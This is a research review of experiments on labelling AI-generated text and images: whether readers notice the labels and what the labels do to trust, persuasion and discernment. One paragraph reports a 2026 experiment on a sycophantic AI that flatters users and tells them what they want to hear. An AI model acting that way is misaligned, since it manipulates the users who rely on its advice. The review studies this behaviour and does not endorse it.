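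Participants rated the text and drafted a WhatsApp message retelling it to a friend before a manipulation check asked whether the text had mentioned its author and, if so, who it was. The main analysis leaves out 54 people who said the researchers should not use their answers. Of the remaining 383 who had received the note, 159 (41.5%) said the text had mentioned an author. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, reported this figure for the news site PsyPost in November 2026. Only 135 people (35%) correctly named ChatGPT or AI. Most of the others who had said yes gave nonsense answers or could not remember. Some were probably guessing, since 7% of the people who saw no note also said the text had named a source.

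The note made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

| Rating | With the note | Without the note | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.21 | 5.38 | 0.14 |
| Interest | 4.66 | 4.76 | 0.07 |
| Ease of understanding | 5.61 | 5.66 | 0.04 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 4.38 | 4.47 | 0.06 |
| Willingness to share | 3.65 | 3.61 | −0.03 |

*Averages on scales from 1 to 7. The effect size is in standard deviations, and a positive value means higher ratings without the note.*

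Trustworthiness ratings came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.061), and the drop became just significant when the researchers included the 54 people they had excluded. Nearly all of the drop came from the text on diets, which scored 5.48 without the note and 5.01 with it. All three texts were accurate, so the experiment could not test whether the note helped readers tell accurate texts from inaccurate ones, and any loss of trust would have been unwarranted.

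### Missing a label and disregarding it

It would be easy to conclude that readers don't care whether AI wrote their nutrition advice. But the average for the labelled group combines people who knew about the AI with a larger number who apparently did not. If a label affects only the people who notice it, then

average effect = share who notice × effect on those who notice

If the note affected only the 35% of readers who noticed it, an average drop in trust of 0.14 standard deviations means a drop of 0.40 among those readers. The 95% confidence interval for the average drop runs from −0.01 to 0.28, so the drop among readers who noticed could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8, which would be large. König and colleagues planned the study to detect an average effect of 0.2, which would require a drop of 0.57 among readers who noticed.

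The 35% may be too low because some people may have read the note but forgotten it by the time they wrote their message. If 70% had noticed it, the same average would mean a drop of only 0.20 among them.

König and colleagues also compared the people who identified AI with everyone else, and found no significant difference in trust. This comparison is limited because the researchers assigned the note at random but could not control who noticed it. People with more education and more nutrition knowledge were more likely to identify AI, and they may judge such texts differently anyway.

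Comparing people who noticed the note with those who missed it can be misleading, as the ratings for sharing show. People who received the note rated their willingness to share at 3.65 on average, almost the same as the 3.61 of people who received no note. Among those who received it, people who identified AI scored 3.34, significantly below the 3.83 of those who did not. If noticing the note had reduced sharing, something else must have raised it among those who missed the note. It seems more likely that careful readers are less inclined to share in the first place.

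The WhatsApp messages are also hard to interpret, because about half of the people writing them had never seen the note. Only 17 of the 569 messages (3%) mentioned AI, which suggests that people rarely mention a label when they retell something, but the rate among those who had seen the note was higher.

If a label has no effect because readers miss it, a publisher can enlarge it or move it to the top of the page. Greater prominence will achieve little if readers already notice and believe the label but rate the text the same. The July 2024 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is a better test of this second possibility, because its manipulation check showed that the great majority of participants believed the label. Whatever the reason, a publisher who plans to put the German note under similar texts should still expect a small average effect.

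### Why surveys overstate noticing

Most label experiments use forced exposure. Participants see one post at a time with the label in plain view and have to answer questions about it before moving on. Researchers then often exclude people who missed the label.

In an image study in August 2024, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025, *Labeling Synthetic Content*) set out to collect 1,000 responses and removed people who did not finish or who gave a wrong answer about what the label said, which left 911. Removing people who got the label wrong is a sensible way to study those who have read it, but it can't show how many people would read one. It may also distort comparisons with the unlabelled group, because that group had no label to misremember and the check would have removed inattentive people mainly from the labelled groups.

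Even direct instructions don't guarantee that people read a label. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, had 40 people from a research campus read news articles in a laboratory. In two of the three sessions, each article had a disclosure at the top, and the researchers told participants to read it first. Six of the 40 later said they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. The researchers excluded them, so the published results cover only people who said they had read the disclosures.

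People scrolling through a feed have no such instructions and much less time. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a study of images of faces, gave participants four seconds with each face, which it describes as longer than people spend on items in feeds and search results. König and colleagues concede that their panel may not have paid much attention, although everyone in it had passed two attention checks. Inattention is normal online, so it would make their experiment more realistic than most. Their result still can't be applied directly to other sites, because a label above the text might work better than the German note, and readers who stop halfway through an article won't see a note at the bottom.

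### What readers take the words and icons to mean

People can like labels without understanding them. In a review of earlier research, Rijsbosch and colleagues cite evidence that users generally value AI labels and would like them on all AI-generated content. They also cite other studies that found confusion about what the labels mean.

In the best-known test of how people understand label wording, Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023) asked participants which content various terms described. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that participants correctly linked "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. The result is encouraging for process labels because, when asked directly, people mostly read "AI-generated" as a statement about how something was made.

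The wording of the labels doesn't specify how much AI did. TikTok's label for creators, as Gao and colleagues quote it, covers content "completely generated or significantly edited by AI", so even a reader who understands the definition can't tell which of the two applies. Without that information, some readers assume full automation, as Altay and Gilardi found with headlines.

Some publishers explain how they used AI. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* (2026) cites a note at the end of an article from KXAN, an American television station. The note says that journalists gathered the facts, AI helped convert the article into its current format, and staff edited and approved the result. Readers learn that people were responsible for the facts, which is relevant to the article's accuracy. By contrast, a label in Google Docs reads "This section resembles AI text", which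 leaves readers to decide whether AI wrote it.

Icons are even less informative. Participants in Kate Kaplan's research on the sparkle icon generally agreed only that it stood for something a little special, as quoted by The Digital Insider. Their confusion is understandable, because Kaplan found that products also use sparkles for visual effects, rewards, personalised advertisements and new content. The publishing platform Medium uses the sparkle to mark premium membership, according to Fast Company Middle East.

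Kaplan expected the sparkle's link with AI to grow stronger, and designers now behave as if it had. Cloudscape's guidance, last updated in December 2025, treats the sparkle as the established symbol for generative AI. Repeated exposure has probably taught many readers this meaning, but agreement among designers doesn't show that it has. Even readers who know the symbol can't always tell whether it marks an AI feature or AI-written text. Purpose-made symbols, such as the EU's icon set, avoid this ambiguity, but readers have to learn them from scratch.

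### Position, colour and detail

Gamage and colleagues made the broadest comparison of designs. They tested ten labels that differed in tone, icon and colour, position, and amount of detail. The tone ranged from neutral descriptions to warnings of danger. Each participant saw eight image posts, either with no labels or with the same design on all of them.

The labels made people more likely to believe that the images were AI-generated or edited, and the label's design affected how much they trusted the label itself. However, four of the eight images were real photographs that also carried the label, so someone who always believed it would have been wrong about half of the images. Trust in a label is useful only if the label is correct, and a persuasive design makes an incorrect label more harmful.

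The experiment is less helpful to a designer choosing between, say, a red label and a grey one. The ten designs differed in several ways at once, and the researchers evaluated each design as a whole. A difference in trust between two designs could therefore come from the colour, the wording, the position or some combination.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of label detail in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*. In November and December 2024, they showed 105 students AI-generated images with one of three labels. The basic label identified the image as AI-generated. A longer one also described the image and named the model, and the longest added a warning that the image might not represent real events accurately. On a five-point scale, students rated the longest label 0.7 points clearer and 1.1 points more informative than the basic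 one. It did not significantly change how believable they found the images.

Students preferred the detailed label and felt better informed by it, but these ratings don't show that it helped anyone judge a picture. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants had to look at the labels, which people could easily ignore elsewhere. Longer labels depend more than short ones on the reader's willingness to read them.

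In a study of news text, Prajod and colleagues also found that most participants (22 of the 34 analysed) preferred detailed disclosures. These were several sentences long and described what the AI had done, confirmed that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. But six participants predicted that people would skip such long notices, as they do with cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a compromise, a short label that readers could expand into a full explanation.

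One short disclosure stated that AI had been used to "add an extra layer to the editing process", and a participant doubted that their mother would understand what this meant. The eye-tracking results may reflect the same difficulty. Readers with one-line labels spent about 19% more time with their eyes fixed on the page than readers with detailed ones, and their eyes jumped between points more often. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short label makes readers wonder what the AI did without telling them, so they search the article for signs of it.

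That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The recordings covered the whole page, so they don't show how long anyone looked at the label. Different people saw each kind of disclosure, and with only 30 usable recordings in total, one group may just have had slower readers. Neither self-reported effort nor pupil size, a physical sign of mental effort, differed noticeably between the labels.

### Labels that only suspect AI

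Platforms that rely on automated detection often can't be sure that AI made something, and some say so in the label. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of doing this in two online experiments with short videos, run in 2025. In the first, 371 people watched three videos in a simulation of Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The videos had either no label or small grey text under the title that read "Content generated by AI" or "Suspected AI, please verify".

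Participants rated how certain they were about the tool used to make the videos, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.0 without a label, 3.8 with the suspicious label and 5.6 with the definite one. This is reasonable evidence that people saw the labels and understood the difference between them.

They then measured intentions to avoid such content, using statements about refusing similar material or avoiding its sources. Avoidance averaged 3.37 without a label and 3.67 with the definite label, which was not a significant difference. It averaged 4.05 with the suspicious label, significantly higher than in either other group. People who felt more confused or uncomfortable also reported more avoidance, which fits the researchers' explanation that unresolved doubt is unpleasant and scrolling past is the easiest way to end it.

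However, the suspicious label also included a request to verify the content, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that request from the effect of uncertainty. "Suspected AI" without "please verify" might have put off fewer people. The experiment also measured only whether viewers said they would avoid the content. If the effect carries over to text, a label like the one in Google Docs could drive readers away from an accurate passage without making anyone check it. Being honest about uncertain detection would then have a drawback that the definite label does not.

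### Declarations and automated detection

The source of a label also affects what readers can infer from it. A creator knows how a post was made but may lie or make mistakes. A detector can mistakenly flag human work as AI-generated or miss work that is. Ten of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues examined describe label designs for creator declarations, automatic labelling, or both.

*Unspectacular Feed*, published in November 2026, tested an interface that distinguishes creators' disclosures from a detector's results. Its image posts carry the label "Disclosed by Uploader" when the creator has declared AI use and "Possible AI Involvement" when only the detector has flagged it. When neither source indicates AI, the post reads "No AI involvement detected". Clicking the label opens a record of the creator's statement and the detector's assessment.

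After exploring nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, 14 of 15 viewers said they understood the difference between a declaration and an automated flag. This is encouraging for such an unfamiliar design, but it measures the viewers' confidence in their own understanding. A checklist had also prompted them to open the records, so the study doesn't show how many would have noticed or opened them unprompted.

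Their understanding seems to have been incomplete. Twelve of the 15 believed the system could identify AI content accurately, but in the researchers' own test on 400 images, it caught 73% of fully generated images and only 35% of those that AI had partly edited. "No AI involvement detected" is therefore weak evidence that a picture was not edited with AI.

The creators' declarations were also inconsistent. The researchers gave 15 creators a fully AI-generated picture of an airstrike to upload. Nine described the technique as scene simulation, and the other six were split across four other categories, including audio cleanup, which doesn't apply to a still image. A viewer who understood that the creator had supplied the label could still be misinformed by it.

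The study also shows why approval of a label is a poor substitute for the other measures. In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers were comfortable with how a post disclosed its use of AI but had little trust that the image was authentic. This combination is a good outcome for fabricated war pictures, and a survey that measured only approval of the disclosure would have missed it.

### Testing cues in ordinary feeds

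The most direct test of noticing would track people's eyes while they scrolled through a feed for their own purposes, unaware that the study concerned labels. The analysis would need to treat the label as a separate region of the screen, as Prajod and colleagues recommend for future work. People can look at a label without reading it, so the test should include an unexpected recall question soon afterwards. Some participants should see no labels, to measure how often people report one that wasn't there.

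Researchers could also randomly assign readers to see a smaller or larger label. If the larger label raised noticing from 30% to 60% and trust fell further, researchers could use the extra fall to estimate how noticing affects readers who would have missed the smaller label. This avoids the weakness in the German comparison, where careful readers selected themselves into the group that noticed. It works only if the label's size doesn't change its message, and a large red label may well come across as a warning.

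Memory errors are a subtler measure of whether readers notice the cue. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues tested whether 101 people spontaneously sorted content by AI and human authorship. The study used a method called "Who Said What?", in which participants see statements from several sources and later try to match each statement to its source. If they confuse one AI source with another more often than with a human, they must have registered which kind of source it was.

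Measuring comprehension requires questions with right and wrong answers. After people read a labelled article, researchers could ask them whether a human had checked it, whether AI wrote all or part of it, and whether the label means that anything in it is false. Such tests should include blind readers, who depend on screen-reading software to announce an icon or a highlighted passage. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) interviewed blind and sighted people and observed them as they looked for AI indicators on real platforms.

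A single session would still be too short to show habituation, the tendency to stop noticing something familiar. Chen and colleagues warn that labels may become less effective as users get used to them. Platforms are best placed to test this because they can show different labels to different users for months and record how often people open them.

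## Whether labels change belief and persuasion

Readers who notice and understand an "AI-generated" label may still believe the text as much as they would without it. In some experiments on text, a label lowered accuracy ratings by a few per cent of the scale, while in others it made no detectable difference. None of three large experiments on policy opinions found labelled text less persuasive than unlabelled text. Most of the fieldwork dates from 2023 and 2024, when many readers had little experience of AI writing.

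### Accuracy ratings of labelled headlines

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two online experiments. In the first, between 31 August and 4 September 2023, almost 2,000 Americans each saw 16 news stories, half of them true, laid out as Facebook posts with a headline and a picture but no source. Each story had two versions, one with the original headline and one with a headline ChatGPT wrote from the full article, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. Half of the participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 (certainly false) to 6 (certainly true), and the rest rated how likely they would be to share it.

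Participants who saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all of ChatGPT's headlines rated those headlines 0.21 points less accurate than participants who saw no labels did (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.33). Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones, so the label roughly cancelled this advantage.

Another group also saw the label on some of the human-written headlines. The combined accuracy and sharing ratings for those headlines fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison. Because AI had no part in writing them, readers were reacting to the label and not to a flaw in the text. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, which suggests that the label didn't help readers tell the two apart.

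The penalty was small compared with that of a harm label. Marking false headlines as false lowered their ratings by 0.56 points. Altay and Gilardi report this as 9.33 percentage points, against 2.66 for the AI label, because they divide by the six points on the scale. The ends of the scale are only five points apart, so 11 and 3 would be easier to compare with other studies. Readers evidently don't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Seeing the labels also did not significantly change their trust in news or journalists in general.

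### What readers assume about automation

Altay and Gilardi argue that the penalty arises because readers imagine a fully automated article. They tested this on 20 and 21 March 2024 with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, who each rated ten headlines. Some participants saw labels without an explanation, while others first read one of three definitions of "AI-generated".

| Definition | What participants read | Change from no label |
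|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −0.10 |
| Weak | A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | Not significant |
| Medium | A journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | Not significant |
| Strong | AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

*Accuracy and sharing ratings combined, on scales from 1 to 6.*

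Participants who were given no definition rated labelled headlines about the same as participants who read the strong definition, and lower than those who read the weak or medium one. This is consistent with readers assuming the strong definition by default. But the confidence interval for the difference between the no-definition and strong-definition groups runs from −0.10 to 0.06, so the true difference could be as large as the labelling penalty itself.

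The weak and medium definitions may instead have worked by reassuring readers that a professional was involved, whatever readers had assumed before. Both definitions mention a journalist, which the bare label does not.

When asked directly, participants agreed that "AI-generated" meant AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they leaned towards disagreeing that AI had chosen the topic (3.29). "Full automation" is therefore slightly too strong, since readers seem to assume that AI wrote the article but not necessarily that no people were involved in producing it.

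A publisher whose journalists use AI for drafting could probably avoid much of the penalty by saying so. But participants in the experiment read the definition, answered a question about it and then read it again, and few visitors to a news site would study an explanation so carefully.

### Labels on misleading images

For images, a process label can reduce belief nearly as much as a harm label does. In their October and December 2023 experiments, Wittenberg and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. The table shows each label's effect on belief in the post's core claim.

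| Label | October 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | −0.14 | about −0.23 |
| Altered | – | about −0.17 |
| Manipulated | −0.27 | – |
| False | −0.23 | – |
| Misleading | – | about −0.21 |
| Misleading and AI-generated | – | −0.34 |
| Misleading and altered | – | −0.28 |

*Standard deviations, compared with no label. A dash means that the experiment did not include the label.*

The approximate figures for December come from average effects in Wittenberg and colleagues' results. They averaged each cue's effect over labels with and without the other cue, and report −0.18 for "AI-generated", −0.12 for "altered" and −0.14 for "misleading". Each process cue's effect was 0.10 smaller when combined with the harm cue, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effects of the single labels follow from these numbers, and adding them up reproduces the published effects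 of the combined labels.

A label combining "AI-generated" and "misleading" lowered belief by 0.34, more than either part alone but less than the 0.44 expected if their effects were independent. Once readers know that AI made a picture, a warning that it may mislead them partly repeats what they already know.

In the headline experiment, by contrast, the "False" label had more than three times the effect of the AI label. The difference makes sense because people treat a photograph as evidence that something happened. An AI-generated picture of an arrest is no evidence that the arrest took place, but a headline reporting the arrest can be true even if AI wrote it. The image results are therefore a poor guide to how much a process label should lower belief in text. Since every image was misleading, the image experiments also could not measure discernment.

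### Articles and their publishers

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, used a complete short article, which gives readers more to judge than the claim in a headline. In mid-2024, the researchers showed 3,861 British adults the article, about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), on a page resembling the BBC News website. The participants came from a random sample of addresses, so they represent the public better than the volunteers in most online panels.

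At the end of the article, half of the participants saw a round "AI" icon and the note "Disclaimer: This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These participants reported less confidence in the article's accuracy, by 0.163 points on a five-point scale (4.1% of the scale's range), and less interest in learning more about basic income, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale (3.2%). Their general concern about misinformation did not change detectably.

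The researchers did not ask whether participants had noticed the note. Many of the German readers missed a similar note, so the effect on people who read this one may well be larger than these averages.

Half of the participants first read a short passage about generative AI and its growing use in the news media. The label's accuracy penalty was 0.083 points with the passage and 0.243 without it. Wang and colleagues had expected the passage to increase the penalty. They suggest that it made AI writing seem more normal and the label less surprising.

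That can explain only part of the change, because the penalty also shrank as confidence in the unlabelled article fell. The paper estimates that the passage raised confidence in the labelled article by about 0.11 points and lowered confidence in the unlabelled one by 0.05. Without the survey weights, which adjust the results to represent the British public, the two shifts are about equal in size. Some readers who had just learned that news organisations use AI may have begun to suspect articles without a label.

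A label can also lower trust in a publisher with little effect on belief in the article. Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, tested this in 2023 with 1,483 Americans. Each read one of three articles generated by the start-up HeyWire AI, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the investigation of Hunter Biden. All three were attributed to an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". A label above the article reduced average trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but barely changed ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness.

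Trust fell most among people who generally trusted the news, and it fell only among those who knew more about how journalists work. It did not fall among people who did not trust the news at all. Publishers would want roughly the opposite, since the readers most likely to value careful reporting lost the most trust.

Toff and Simon also found that the label lowered trust mainly when the article had no list of sources. When the page listed the reports the AI had used, most of the loss of trust disappeared. Links let readers check the facts, and perhaps also show that the outlet has nothing to hide.

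This experiment probably tested an unusually damaging label, because its wording came from HeyWire's own description of its system. Altay and Gilardi point out that this description presented the AI as fully autonomous. The outlet's name, however, may have reduced the label's measured effect by hinting at AI even without a label. Among participants who saw no label and left a comment, 18.6% mentioned AI.

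### Policy opinions after reading a labelled message

Lower ratings of a text's accuracy matter less if readers go on to accept its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues tested whether they do on 1 and 2 July 2024. They had GPT-4o write four messages of about 100 words each. Two argued against geoengineering and drug importation, and two argued for paying college athletes and making social media platforms liable for harmful posts. The researchers picked issues on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages would have a chance to persuade. Each of 1,601 Americans rated one proposal from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated the proposal again.

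The labels were hard to miss. One group learned that they would receive information "generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". They picked one of ten numbered models, and the next page attributed the message to that model. A second group went through the same steps with human policy experts, and a third received the message described only as "information".

| Attribution | Average shift towards the message |
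|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 |
| None | 9.35 |

Across all three groups, the messages moved opinions by 9.74 points. After adjustment for topic and initial opinion, the shift with the AI label differed by 0.11 points from the shift with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and by −1.04 points from the shift with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Accuracy ratings did not differ significantly either.

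In the 2026 journal version of their study, Gallegos and colleagues report that 92.0% of participants who saw a label believed it, with 94.6% in the AI group and 89.3% in the human group. The preprint's abstract gave 94.6% as the figure for both groups combined. These figures may overstate how many people actively believed the label. According to the preprint's appendix, participants also passed the manipulation check if they had not questioned the authorship before the researchers raised it, so someone who felt unsure when asked could be counted as believing the label.

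The word "expert" is a more serious problem, because no platform labels posts as the work of an expert AI and the word may have offset any distrust that "AI" alone would have caused. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used a plainer cue that combined a statement that the chatbot was an AI with the EU label for AI-generated content. Conversations raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. The adjusted difference was 0.06, and 97.8% of those who saw the label recalled it afterwards. So AI can still persuade people when the label makes no claim to expertise, at least in a conversation. However, people talking to a chatbot may already assume that it is an AI, in which case the label added little information.

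The basic income experiment found a similar result. The ChatGPT note lowered support for the policy by only 0.022 points on a five-point scale. But Wang and colleagues measured support only after people had read the article, and everyone read one, so it is unclear how much the article persuaded anybody. Comparing the article's two versions is more informative. The version that gave only the benefits produced 0.31 points more support than the version that gave both sides, and the note did not detectably reduce this difference.

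Even explicit warnings may change what people think of an AI more than how much its advice influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people responded to a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users or tells them what they want to hear. A basic AI disclosure did not significantly change any perception of the system. Warnings about sycophancy lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had limited effect on people's susceptibility to the advice.

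Some studies find that an AI label weakens persuasion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made messages correcting health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 participants, in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The reduction was larger when participants thought they were talking to a person. Readers of medical advice may depend more on the source than readers of a policy argument do, since few can assess the medical evidence themselves.

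The largest body of related evidence concerns how persuasive AI and human communicators are, rather than the effect of labels. A meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and human communicators were equally able to change attitudes, but AI was less able to change what people intended to do. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* stresses that who produced a message is a separate matter from what readers learn about its origin. A fair test of a label therefore keeps the message the same and changes only what readers are told about its origin.

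### How large an effect the null results exclude

"No significant effect" could mean that a label does nothing or that the experiment was too small to detect its effect. The confidence intervals show which effect sizes are consistent with the data.

For Gallegos and colleagues, the lower end of the interval is a loss of 1.73 points. Unlabelled messages moved opinions by 9.35 points, so

largest plausible loss = 1.73 / 9.35 ≈ 18.5%

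The result therefore makes it unlikely that a label removes a fifth or more of a message's persuasive effect, but a label could still remove a tenth. Gallegos and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of three points between the AI and human labels, and they acknowledge that smaller effects could matter across a large population.

The unlabelled group's beliefs about authorship make the test somewhat weaker than this. When asked, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. The label could therefore raise the share who thought it was AI by at most about 64 percentage points, from 31% to 95%. If the label affects persuasion only by changing people's minds about authorship, the largest plausible loss among the people whose minds it changes is 1.73 / 0.64, or 2.7 points, which is 29% of the shift an unlabelled message produced.

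Some of the shift may not have been persuasion. Participants saw their earlier answer when they rated the proposal again, and some may have moved in the direction they thought the researchers wanted. The study had no control group that rated the proposal twice without reading a message. If only six of the nine points were real persuasion, a loss of 1.73 points would again be 29% of that effect.

The chatbot experiment had a similar result. Its preregistered test ruled out effects larger than 3.7 points in either direction. That limit is fairly loose, since 3.7 points is 29% of the shift without a label. The 90% confidence interval is narrower and puts the largest reduction in the shift at 1.97 points, or 16%.

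For basic income, the interval excludes a drop in support larger than about 0.11 points on the five-point scale. The experiment is less informative about whether the label weakens one-sided arguments, because the label could have removed up to half of the one-sided article's advantage without the experiment detecting it.

None of this evidence supports the idea that labels are a strong defence against persuasive AI text. A label could still make the text modestly less persuasive, or modestly more persuasive.

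### Why accuracy ratings and persuasion results differ

The experiments used different scales, so the next table expresses each result as a percentage of the distance between the ends of the scale.

| Text and fieldwork | Perceived accuracy | Policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 2023 | −4.2 (−6.6 to −1.6) | – |
| Headlines, 2024 | −2.4 (−4.0 to −0.8) | – |
| News articles, 2023 | −1.0 (−3.2 to 1.2) | – |
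| Basic income article, 2024 | −4.1 (−5.8 to −2.4) | −0.6 (−2.8 to 1.7) |
| Policy messages, 2024 | −0.4 (−2.7 to 2.0) | 0.1 (−1.7 to 2.0) |
| Chatbot conversations, published 2026 | – | 0.1 (−2.4 to 2.5) |

*AI label compared with no label, with 95% confidence intervals, some of them calculated from published standard errors or standard deviations. A dash means no comparable result.*

When readers rate a text's accuracy, they are judging the text itself, and a note about its origin is an obvious thing to consider. When they say what they want the government to do, their answers also depend on their values and on whatever else they know. The right-hand column therefore does not necessarily show that readers doubt a labelled text but accept its argument anyway.

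In the basic income experiment, readers trusted the accuracy of the one-sided article 0.10 points less than that of the balanced one, but they supported the policy more after reading the one-sided article. They seem to have recognised that it was advocacy and still been persuaded by it.

But the label results are also consistent with a small loss of credibility carrying over fully to persuasion, because the effect could be too small for these experiments to detect. Suppose persuasion is proportional to perceived accuracy. The unlabelled messages in the study by Gallegos and colleagues scored 64 out of 100 for perceived accuracy, so a label that cut this by four points, as in the basic income experiment, would lower it by about 6%. The shift in opinion would also fall by 6%, from 9.35 points to about 8.75. An experiment of the same design would need roughly 20,000 participants across the two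 groups to detect this 0.6-point difference reliably.

The results in the accuracy column are harder to reconcile. The accuracy penalty was 3.7 percentage points larger for the basic income article than for the policy messages, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Differences in the texts, labels, questions or readers probably explain it.

The wording of the labels is an obvious possible explanation, because "Expert AI model" encourages confidence and "Disclaimer" encourages caution. Altay and Gilardi expect small changes in wording to matter little, since rather different labels have produced similar penalties. However, none of the labels they compare praised the AI.

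The texts also differed. Gallegos and colleagues asked GPT-4o to include two expert sources and a quotation in every message. The basic income article mostly reported what unnamed advocates and critics say, and the headlines named no source. In Toff and Simon's study, listing sources largely removed the loss of trust in the outlet. Perhaps readers rely on the label when the text gives them nothing else to judge by.

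Familiarity with AI may also play a part. In the basic income experiment, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were unsure. Among the American volunteers who read the policy messages, 39% used a chatbot at least weekly. British readers who first read the passage about AI showed a penalty of only 2.1% of the scale, which is consistent with the American results. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the headline experiments also recruited online volunteers and found a penalty.

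The wording of the question may also affect the results. Both Gallegos and colleagues and Toff and Simon asked readers how accurate the text was "to the best of your knowledge", which directs them to what they know about the subject. Wang and colleagues asked how much confidence readers had in the accuracy of the information, which is closer to asking whether they trust the source. An experiment could test all these explanations by showing readers one message with and without named sources, varying the label and the question, and recording how often they already use AI.

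Every estimate depends on the comparison group. Gallegos and colleagues consider no label the right baseline for judging a disclosure rule, because human writing would normally carry none. That is reasonable when a rule is new, but once readers expect all AI text to carry a label, they may take unlabelled text to be human. The rule's effect would then move towards the difference between the AI and human labels. For that comparison, the experiment does not rule out a larger loss of persuasion, up to 2.89 of the 10.73 points by which a message labelled as a human expert's moved opinions, or 27%.

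## Whether labels help readers tell true from false

AI labels did not improve discernment, the gap between readers' ratings of true and false items, in any of four experiments that included both. The gap barely changed for Altay and Gilardi's headlines or for a set of Chinese health texts, and it narrowed slightly in a large study of posts with images. In an experiment with Chinese science posts, the gap disappeared because the label made false posts seem more credible and true posts less credible. This result would be alarming if it held generally, because China already requires labels on AI-generated content.

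### Science posts in the style of Weibo

For *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) recruited 433 people through the Chinese survey platform Credamo between March and May 2024. Each person read eight short posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Four posts were about food safety and four about preventing disease, and half of each set was false. GPT-4 wrote all the posts from articles on an official Chinese site that debunks rumours. It kept the article's scientific argument for the correct posts and turned the rumour into plausible pseudo-science for the false ones.

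The survey software put a red notice reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI" above some of the posts at random. Participants knew that some posts would be wrong. They rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5 immediately after reading it.

The label made people trust the false posts more and the correct ones less, the opposite of what Lin and Zhang had predicted. The difference between these two effects was far too large to attribute to random variation in the ratings (F = 213.91).

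The size of the effect is easy to misread. The most prominent number in the results is −0.922, which looks like a change in the credibility of false posts. It is actually the interaction, the difference between the label's effects on the two kinds of post. The statistical model uses correct posts with a label as its reference point. Compared with those, correct posts without a label scored 0.209 higher and false posts with a label scored 0.087 higher. For false posts without a label, all three coefficients apply:

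0.209 + 0.087 − 0.922 = −0.626

| | Correct posts | False posts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the label | +0.21 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| With the label | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Effect of the label | −0.21 | +0.71 | −0.92 |

*Points on a scale from 1 to 5, relative to correct posts with the label. Calculated from Lin and Zhang's coefficients.*

The label lowered the credibility ratings of correct posts by about 0.2 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.7. Averaged over all posts, it raised ratings by 0.25 points, which agrees with the separate test of the label's overall effect (F = 63.9). Readers rated correct posts 0.84 points above false ones without the label, but rated the two about equally with it.

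### Why false posts might gain credibility

Lin and Zhang's explanation has two stages. First, the label triggers the machine heuristic, so readers assume that the post is objective and accept false claims. Readers who then think harder consider how well the post explains things, and at this stage a different stereotype, that AI is competent but cold, counts against correct posts. Lin and Zhang add that official optimism about technology in China may strengthen the first reaction, which would explain why Western studies had not found this pattern.

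It isn't clear why each stage should apply to only one kind of post. The false posts imitated popular science, so they offered explanations too, and the correct posts contained facts that should have benefited from seeming objective. The experiment measured neither stage, but it did measure how much participants cared about each topic, which should matter if only careful readers reach the second stage. Caring more made no consistent difference, and on disease prevention the label boosted false posts more among participants who cared more.

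A simpler possibility is that the label made readers unsure, so they chose ratings near the middle of the scale. The way Lin and Zhang selected their posts seems to favour this explanation. They tested 16 drafts on 50 people and kept correct posts that scored above 3.5 and false ones that averaged between 1.5 and 2.5. Any shift towards 3 would therefore raise the ratings of false posts and lower those of correct ones.

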